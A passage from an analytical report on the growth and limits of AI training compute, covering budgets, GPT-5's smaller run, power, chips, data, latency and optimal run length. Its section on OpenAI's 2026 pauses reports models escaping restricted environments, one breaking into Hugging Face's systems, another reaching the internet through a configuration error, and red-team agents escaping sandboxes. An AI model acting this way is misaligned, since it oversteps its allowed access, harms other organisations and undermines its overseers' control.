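The agreement is partly luck, since the figures cover different periods and different things. The price figure starts three years after the compute figure, and it covers all AI chips sold, including those used to serve customers. Growth in performance per dollar was also uneven. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new purchases. Still, the share does not depend much on the growth rate of compute. It is 29% if compute grew fourfold a year and 22% if it grew sixfold, the two ends of Epoch's interval. If performance per dollar had grown only 1.3-fold a year over the whole period, the share would be 16%.

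Without higher budgets, training runs would be far smaller. The compute that a fixed budget buys, growing 1.49-fold a year, increases 11-fold in six years, so a developer with GPT-3's budget could have trained a model with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. That is a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

This arithmetic does not show what would have happened if chips had stayed expensive. Cheaper computation may have persuaded companies to spend more, because each dollar bought a better model. If they would otherwise have kept their budgets low, cheaper chips would account for more than a quarter of the growth. In turn, heavy spending on AI gave chip makers a reason to design better chips for it. Longer runs also complicate the calculation, because each extra month adds to the spending of a developer that rents chips, while one that already owns them mainly gives up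 other uses of them.

Before 2010, by contrast, researchers with the same modest budgets every year, and no particular wish for larger models, could have produced almost the whole trend simply by using up-to-date computers. Sevilla and colleagues found that training runs grew 1.5-fold a year in that era. Moore's law alone gives growth of 1.4-fold a year, which is nearly nine-tenths of that on a logarithmic scale, though the comparison is rough because Moore's law describes transistors and not prices.

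Cheaper computers cannot explain the growth since 2020 in the same way. Developers, and in some cases investors, chose to approve budgets that rose 3.5-fold a year. Total spending on computation has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is growth of about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These totals cover everything the companies do with their chips, including serving customers, so they show a willingness to spend on computation in general rather than a decision about any single run.

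### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

If a company always trained the largest model it could afford, it would be hard to tell whether it had a choice. Departures from the trend are better evidence, and the best-known is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Earlier whole-numbered GPT models had each taken roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue the pattern. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February.

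In September 2025, Epoch AI attributed the decrease to new post-training methods for reasoning models, which researchers had developed around September 2024. With these methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also cost far less, because developers had been using only about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Epoch estimated that the new methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies from one test to another.

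That explains how OpenAI could do well with less compute, but not why it used less. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or post-trained a smaller model until the total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch says both would have taken too long. Post-training at a larger scale needs more data, which takes time to design and collect, and more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on large models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster.

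OpenAI's desire for cheaper models may also have contributed, but Epoch gave this explanation little weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller, cheaper one.

On this account, time limited the size of GPT-5, and OpenAI might have trained a larger model with another year. A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation. Epoch cites projections that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company had more computing power in the year it trained the smaller model. Capacity across the industry had also outgrown the size of training runs. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. At that rate, a run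 the size of Grok 4's would take about five weeks. This does not show what OpenAI could have done in early 2025, but it counts against the idea that the industry had reached the largest run its hardware allowed.

Epoch also predicted in September 2025 that the decrease would be temporary. Post-training compute could grow quickly only while it was a small part of the total. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months, fast enough to rise from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would roughly double the compute for the whole run. Developers would then have to increase total compute again, so GPT-6 would probably take more than GPT-4.5. Epoch acknowledged that it could be wrong if good text or suitable RL tasks ran short.

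The forecast was probably correct. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model came from its largest-ever training run, at its Stargate site in Texas. If "largest" refers to compute, Astra used more than GPT-4.5. If it refers to the number of chips, this is less certain, because a short run on 100,000 chips might only match the higher estimate for GPT-4.5.

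If the size of training runs had followed an unbiased random walk from GPT-5, it would have passed GPT-4.5 less than half the time, whereas a developer pushing towards larger runs would almost certainly have passed it eventually. The outcome therefore favours a push over chance, but perhaps only by a factor of two or three. Epoch's reasoning is stronger evidence than the outcome alone, because Epoch gave a specific cause for the decrease and said in advance when that cause would stop applying.

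### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then still in development, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. OpenAI slowed its training in response to both the break-in and this finding.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, says that the company had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. A significant number of other jobs also remained paused, and the new security requirements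 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The delayed large runs were for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not determine the size of the model that customers received in September.

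A second pause followed within weeks. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said on 23 October that it had repaired these flaws and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

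These pauses are the clearest public cases of a developer holding back a run it had the chips for. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for such a pause, because it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. A shortage of chips or power would have left the two companies less room to make different choices.

The choice was not entirely free, though, because an AI company whose models had just broken into another company's systems would have come under pressure to act, and OpenAI had already published a framework that ties development to safeguards. Axios also notes that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI postponed its runs, but its statements don't suggest that it made them smaller.

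Pauses this short are almost impossible to detect in data on training compute. At fivefold growth a year, the trend rises 6% in two weeks and 5% in 11 days. The hold on the largest run may have lasted longer, but even in two months the trend would rise only 31%, and a "confident" estimate of a model's compute can be wrong by a factor of three. Outsiders know that these decisions affected training only because the company said so.

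The new safeguards could have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference (the computation a model does to produce output). RL involves a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before the software can reward it. If the overhead applied to a whole run and total compute stayed fixed, about 83% of it would be left for training. Analysts would also have to decide whether to count the monitoring as part of the run.

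### Company statements as evidence

OpenAI mentioned its "largest planned frontier RL run" before the run took place, but did not give its size or compare it with earlier runs. The phrase may mean that the run would be larger than any before it, or only that it was the largest of those planned.

The statements about Astra are similarly vague. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss internal details when asked about the model's size and architecture, and gave the number of chips instead. He also said that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment, so it is unclear how many operations went into making the model more capable. It is natural for a company to publish a chip count, since the figure is impressive and reveals little to competitors.

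Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar count, but he is not an independent source because Nvidia sold the chips. PC Gamer reported the number inconsistently, with 100,000 chips in its headline and more than 100,000 "server racks" in its text. Each rack of the type Huang named holds 72 chips, so the text's figure would mean more than seven million chips. An analyst who used it would overstate the size of the run by a factor of about 70.

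Statements about plans are even weaker evidence. PC Gamer also reports that 400,000 chips are due to come online for whatever follows Astra. With four times as many chips, OpenAI could do a run four times as large without running it longer or using faster chips, but it could equally use them for several smaller runs or to serve customers.

OpenAI's account of its pauses is more believable because it had little to gain from telling customers and investors that its research was late, and because the details agree across several documents. Even so, a company that has just had a serious accident benefits from appearing careful, and outsiders could check very little. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review. OpenAI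 told the evaluators that it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

Public statements can also come late. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until more than three weeks later. Anyone who relied on public statements in the meantime would have recorded a pause three times as long as the real one. The reasons for GPT-5's departure from the trend, the most important so far, come mainly from analysts at Epoch, who reconstructed them from outside OpenAI.

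The incidents may lead to better records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. If that documentation included the planned compute and outside evaluators could read it, they would know the intended size of a run before it finished.

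## Physical limits: power, chips, data and communication

How large a training run can get, now or in 2030, depends on electric power, the supply of chips, training data and how fast chips can exchange results. OpenAI probably had enough chips for a larger run when it trained GPT-5, and it had enough for the runs it held back in 2026.

These constraints differ in how they could be relaxed, if at all. Fixed limits follow from laws of nature, such as the speed of light, and no amount of spending can change them. Building limits depend on how many power stations, factories and data centres exist, and they rise as industry builds more, at a pace that depends on permits and construction times. Method limits apply only to the way developers currently train models, so a new technique could remove them.

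### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be technically feasible in 2030. It started from fourfold growth a year, which would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. It then estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. One is latency, the delay before one chip can use another's result. The table gives Epoch's 80% ranges and the kind of limit each constraint is.

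| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Kind of limit | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Building | Power stations, grid connections, more efficient chips |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Building | Factories for chip packaging and memory |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Method | Training on data that models generate |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Method, with a fixed floor from the speed of light | Larger batches, models with fewer layers, faster links |

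Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit their size first, followed by chips. It left open whether anyone would pay for runs that large.

That conclusion is stronger than the power range supports. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ is halfway between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰, so if the range is symmetrical, there was about an even chance that the power supply would allow a run of that size. But Epoch's power figures were cautious, because they assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected, although a determined company could pay for new power stations.

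If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will reach the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in Epoch's forecast before the end of 2030. Starting from the 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the trend implied for September 2026, it would reach that size in the spring of 2029. If Grok 4 was still the largest run that September, it would take until the middle of 2030.

### From gigawatts to operations

Epoch's power estimate began with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, developers to double that efficiency by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

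One can also calculate forwards from the power supply:

C = (P / p) × f × u × t

P is the power available to the run, and p is the power needed for one H100-equivalent, meaning as much computing capacity as one H100 provides. The peak speed of an H100-equivalent is f, the utilisation is u, and the running time in seconds is t.

An H100 draws 700 W. Other equipment in the cluster nearly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, bringing the total to about 1,700 W per chip. If chips are four times as efficient in 2030, the same computing capacity would need 425 W. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Epoch assumed that training achieves 40% of that peak. A 5 GW site could then support 11.8 million H100-equivalents performing 9.4 × 10²¹ useful operations a second. Over 300 days, that makes 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the whole site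 works on one run and nothing breaks.

A 300-day run would be unusually long, however, as runs rarely exceed six months before their chips and methods go out of date, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The next table applies the same assumptions to three amounts of power.

| Power for one run in 2030 | 90 days | 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 0.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
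| 9 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 16 GW | 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

These amounts come from two 2025 projections. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, estimated that the largest run of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates from past growth, in which the leading system's power demand doubled every year. It projects a system of two million chips that would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. That is 4,500 W per chip, so each chip would have to be far more powerful than an H100. Even with 9 GW, a three-month run would fall short of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

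Epoch assumed that chips would become 1.28 times as efficient each year, which now looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, when the biggest sites were approaching a gigawatt. That is at most about 670 W per H100-equivalent, down from 1,700 W in 2024. If efficiency improves only 1.28-fold a year from now on, p will be about 240 W at the end of 2030, and every figure in the table would be three quarters higher. Much of the recent gain came from replacing one generation of chips with the next, so efficiency may not keep improving as quickly.

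### The largest sites and the power grid

Colossus 2 in Memphis, the site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Colossus 1 was the largest site when it opened in the late summer of 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Between the two, sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were each the largest for a time. Epoch AI fitted a line to ten record-holders and found that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch estimates most capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it varied the figures at random to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

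At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is almost 20 times the total compute used to train Grok 4 and three times what the trend implied for September 2026. Power at a single site therefore did not prevent anyone from keeping up with the trend in 2026. But a developer may not have a whole site to itself. Epoch lists Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside its owner, and warns that a data centre does not always work as one training cluster.

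The margin should be much smaller by early 2028. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January of that year, enough for 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would reach about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. The computing capacity of the largest site would grow only 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. Developers could still stay on the trend by training for longer, combining sites or using faster arithmetic.

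Builders can do little to change the outlook for 2028, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Most of the sites that could be the largest in 2028 are already under construction or at least planned. After reviewing these candidates, Epoch thought it unlikely that the size of the largest site would grow faster than its past trend before the end of that year. There is still time to start new projects for 2030.

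The main difficulty with power is getting enough of it to one place. American power stations generated 477 GW on average in 2023, so a 9 GW system would use about 2% of that. But it would need more than the country's largest power station, the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee Dam, can supply. Builders can put up gas and solar plants in under two years once they have permits, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Delivering the electricity to one site takes longer. Transformers can take two years to arrive, new power stations wait about five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a 2 GW system in 2028 as likely feasible but predicts that a 9 GW system would face severe problems with permits and equipment, and perhaps local opposition.

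A developer that trains across several sites can draw on more of the national supply. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the capacity of American data centres to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch guessed that the company with the largest share would have a third of this 30 GW and could use 80% of that third for one run, which gives about 8 GW, with a range from 2 to 45 GW.

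Epoch's 30 GW figure for the United States now looks low. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. At 670 to 1,700 W each, these chips would need 13 to 34 GW. That total is worldwide, but AI data centres have clearly obtained power faster than Epoch forecast.

### Chip production

Epoch expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100%. The bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Silicon wafers were not scarce. The two million H100s planned for 2024 would take only about 5% of the capacity of the production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors.

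Epoch also assumed that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Multiplying this by the expected growth in the number of chips made gives growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year in the computing power produced. The actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold, which is within the forecast range.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy 16 million H100-equivalents for six months at 40% utilisation. That is four fifths of all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that installed capacity will keep growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate the world would have about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, and the run would need just over 1% of them.

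Chip production becomes a tighter limit if runs keep growing fivefold a year. The report estimates that in 2025 the largest runs used about 2.5% of installed capacity while they were under way. If runs grow fivefold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, that share more than doubles annually. It would reach 26%, Epoch's central estimate of the share one run could use (range 16% to 40%), in about three years and 100% in under five. Developers can put this off by training for longer or switching to 8-bit arithmetic, but each doubling of speed or running time gains only about 11 months. After that, the largest run could grow no faster than the world's stock of chips, unless its developer acquired a larger share.

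### Moving data between chips

The calculations so far assume that a cluster ten times as large does ten times as much work. This stops being true when chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To multiply two square matrices with d rows each, a chip does about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers in or out of its memory, or 2d/3 operations for every number moved. With 30,000 rows the chip does 20,000 operations per number, and with 3,000 rows it does only 2,000. A chip therefore needs to move data faster, relative to its arithmetic speed, when the matrices are smaller.

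When a developer adds chips to a run, each one gets a smaller slice of every matrix. The chips also have to exchange partial results over a network that is much slower than their own memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the smallest slice that keeps a machine busy:

d = 4R / 3B

R is the number of multiply-and-add operations the machine can do each second, and B is how many numbers it can receive over the network each second. For a machine with eight H100s, R is about 4 × 10¹⁵ and B is 2 × 10¹¹, so the slice needs about 26,000 rows and columns. Larger models have larger matrices to divide into slices. But under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the number of chips needed to finish on time grows faster than the number of slices of that size.

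For a three-month run on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit is gradual, since doubling the number of chips beyond this point still speeds up training, but only by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7. They consider the estimate accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, because small changes in its inputs have large effects.

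The finding weakens Epoch's 2030 forecast, which set a limit for latency but otherwise assumed that chips in a large cluster would stay as busy as they are today. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be ten times the size at which H100s start to lose efficiency. It would still be possible but would need more chips and power than the forecast implies, unless networks improved.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several such improvements:

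| Network connecting the H100s | Run size at which efficiency starts to fall |
|---|---|
| As sold in 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The fast links used inside a machine extended to the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Part of this limit thus comes from how machines are built, and hardware makers have started to raise it. Fast links join eight chips in the standard H100 machine and 72 in the racks that Nvidia's chief executive named when he described the training of GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published a new estimate of the point at which such racks lose efficiency.

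### The latency wall

Companies can increase bandwidth by adding cables and switches, but they can't reduce latency the same way. Some steps in training have to happen one after another. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it, and each batch needs the parameters as updated by the previous batch. If every step takes some minimum time, the whole run has a minimum time too, however many chips it uses.

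Suppose the model has L layers, each with two matrix multiplications, and τ is the minimum time for one multiplication and the exchange that follows it. Going forwards and backwards through the model takes at least 4Lτ per batch. With N parameters, 20 tokens for each parameter and B tokens in a batch, there are 20N/B batches. The run fits into a time t only if

4Lτ × 20N/B ≤ t

Epoch AI assumes a model with 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month training run. Each batch then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so the run can process at most 1.8 billion batches. That is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Exceeding that amount of compute with these methods would require a longer run.

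Larger batches are the most promising way around this limit. Doubling the batch size allows a model with twice as many parameters and a run with four times the compute. But a batch is only used to estimate which way each parameter should change. Above a certain "critical" size, more examples improve that estimate very little, so the extra computation is largely wasted.

Better models can use larger batches, because their remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample, but how much larger is an open question. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows roughly with the sixth root of compute, which gives the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP limit on efficient training. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would raise the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. A third rule,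 from Zhang and colleagues in 2024, puts it at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. These estimates span five orders of magnitude for the same chips, so this is mainly a limit of training methods.

Using fewer layers would help too, since halving L has the same effect on the wall as doubling B. Researchers have published little on how many layers a large model needs. Developers could also train on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but they would get a worse model for the same compute.

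Epoch's 2030 forecast gives a similar range for the latency limit, 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP, from very different inputs. It allows batches of 60 million tokens and runs of nine months, which raise the limit. It also assumes slower communication, and one of its worked examples implies a model with more than 800 layers, both of which lower the limit. The two estimates therefore agree partly by coincidence.

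### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can divide each batch among several data centres. Every site keeps a copy of the model, processes its share of the batch, and exchanges corrections with the others once per batch.

The speed of light limits how quickly distant data centres can synchronise during training. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre ring of optical fibre connecting the main American data-centre regions. Light in fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and each update requires two rounds. A 300-day run could therefore include at most about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that allows about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so Epoch concluded that distance would not be the main obstacle.

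That conclusion again depends on the batch size. With batches of 4 million tokens, the same ring would allow a run of only about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the one Epoch was forecasting. Sites closer together would have shorter delays.

Bandwidth between sites limits the size of a training run, but developers can raise this limit by building more network capacity. At each update, the sites have to exchange a correction for every parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single top-end switch from 2024 would need about five seconds per exchange, which would cap a 300-day run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch expected developers to install between 8 and 32 switches for each pair of sites, and expected the switches themselves to improve, which would raise the cap to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Laying more fibre costs little compared with the chips it connects.

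In 2026 Epoch AI described training across separate campuses as still uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier. Google reported using several data centres for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, but it is unclear how far apart they were in either case.

### Text, repetition and generated data

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes

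C = 0.3 D²

so a given stock of data implies a largest sensible run. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which corresponds to 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens if developers use only existing collections, or as large as 3,000 trillion with private data. Because compute grows with the square of the data, that uncertainty alone makes a 900-fold difference to the largest run.

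The largest known training sets of 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI finds that datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that pace they would reach 500 trillion tokens in early 2028. The web is growing far more slowly, by perhaps 50% between 2024 and 2030.

Developers can get more out of a limited supply of text by training on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition gradually disappeared. Their largest models had about 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. If it does hold, four passes over the web would be equivalent to 2,000 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

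The top of Epoch's range for the largest training run that data would allow, 2 × 10³² FLOP, depends heavily on training on the same data repeatedly. Epoch illustrated this figure with high estimates for text, images and video, which add up to 6 quadrillion tokens. It doubled them to allow for growth by 2030, removed 80% as low-quality, and assumed ten passes over the rest. With four passes, the largest run would use about a sixth as much compute.

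Epoch estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It treated each image or second as worth 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens to the supply of training data. But the right figure could be anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, and it isn't clear that training on video makes a model better at reasoning in text.

Synthetic data, which models write themselves, could remove the limit. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A program can run code against tests or check the steps of a proof, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep those that pass. By Epoch's rough calculation, generating a full training set this way would take about as much compute as training on it, so the total would double. DeepMind devoted an even larger share of compute to generating data for AlphaGo Zero, using about 100 times as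 much to simulate games as to train the network. The main risk is that models trained on the output of other models get worse with each generation, as Gilestro's image generator did.

Epoch left synthetic data out of its 2024 forecast because the evidence for it was thin, but that evidence has since become stronger. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models is a form of training on generated data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. In 2025 Epoch concluded that compute could keep growing even if human-written data grew much more slowly than before. The stock of text is therefore a limit on particular training methods, and developers have partly escaped it. In place of more text, they need tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, and nobody has published an estimate of how many such tasks exist. Human text may remain the better source for subjects in which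 checking is slow or a matter of opinion.

### Limits set by physics itself

The most fundamental limit on computing concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 drawing 700 W uses 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, as much as it would take to erase 120 million bits at the Landauer bound. An 8-bit multiplication has to erase far fewer than that. Even if it erased 1,000, the chip would be using about 120,000 times the minimum.

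Today's transistors will stop improving well before they reach that bound, because they have to switch reliably despite random thermal motion, they leak current, and charging the wires between them takes energy. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that processors made from such transistors could perform at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as the processors of the time. At Epoch's assumed improvement of 1.28-fold a year, that gain would take more than 20 years. This is a method limit, since other kinds of device might do better, but no replacement is close to mass production.

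On the forecast's assumptions for 2030, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use as much electricity as three million American households use in a year. The arithmetic alone would use the same amount as 1,200 households at the estimated limit for present transistors, and the same amount as 16 households at the Landauer bound if each operation erased 1,000 bits. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use even less, but nobody has built one that could train a large model.

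Fivefold annual growth would close even these large gaps quickly. If the power supply stayed constant, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would support just over three years of that growth, and a 120,000-fold gain a little more than seven.

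## Economic limits: money, time and competing uses of chips

Time and money may stop the growth of training runs long before physics does. Training for longer is the simplest way to get more operations out of the same chips, and longer training accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. But a developer that trains for too long will finish with a worse model than a rival that started later with better chips and methods.

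### Why a run has a best length

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early leaves more time to train, while starting late means that the same money buys better chips. If chips improve at a continuous rate g and the run lasts L years, the compute available by the deadline is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

Starting a day later improves the chips by a fraction g/365 and shortens the run by a fraction 1/(365L). Waiting pays as long as the first fraction is larger, so the best length is

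L = 1/g

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) derived this rule in *The longest training run* and applied it to several cases. Performance per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years, a g of 0.281, so the best run would last 3.6 years. Better training methods are another reason to wait, because a developer usually settles on its method at the start. Adding their rate of improvement, 0.541, cuts the best length to 1.2 years. If the developer's budget also grows at a rate of 1.03 while it waits, the best length falls to 6.5 months.

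A growing budget is a reason to wait only if the developer can't add chips during the run. If it can, it loses nothing by starting now and spending new money as it arrives. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case that combines better methods with adding chips during the run, and it gives 10.2 months.

The rule fits developers that own their chips better than those that rent. A renter pays only for the hours it uses, so it should wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. That works if the run needs only a small part of the capacity available to rent. It works less well for the largest runs, because they need a lot of that capacity and chips in very large clusters spend more of their time waiting for data.

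### When runs will reach that length

With newer inputs, Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. The best length is then

L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years

or 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Better methods account for most of the pressure to keep runs short. Without them the best length would be 3.3 years, so a developer that wanted only the largest possible number of operations would train for far longer than one that wanted the best model.

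Among the top five language models since 2020, training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace they would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, although the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, puts the first full-year runs around March 2029. The first trend would reach a full year by May 2028, about ten months earlier. The second analysis had running times for only 19 models, and either projection could easily be off by a year or two.

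Runs may keep getting longer past the optimum of 8.6 months, because effective compute (operations adjusted for better methods) changes little near it. On these figures, a year-long run delivers 94% as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run, and a four-month run delivers 80%. A developer that needs to release a model before a competitor therefore loses little by training for four months.

If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4) instead of fivefold, or 46-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. Epoch's second analysis implies a slightly larger loss. Compute for the top five runs grew 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted exactly one year. Elsewhere, the analysis gives a figure of 2.4-fold a year for growth in the computing power behind these runs, which would make the loss larger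 still.

Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, if there are enough chips to add.

### The share of chips that one run can use

The largest run cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips. If runs grow fivefold a year and supply 2.5-fold, the largest run's share doubles every year and, starting from q, reaches the whole supply after

ln(1/q) / ln(5/2.5) years

The starting shares in the table are illustrative, though the middle one matches an estimate for the largest runs of 2025. The last column assumes that runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, so the computing power they use has to grow only 3.6-fold a year.

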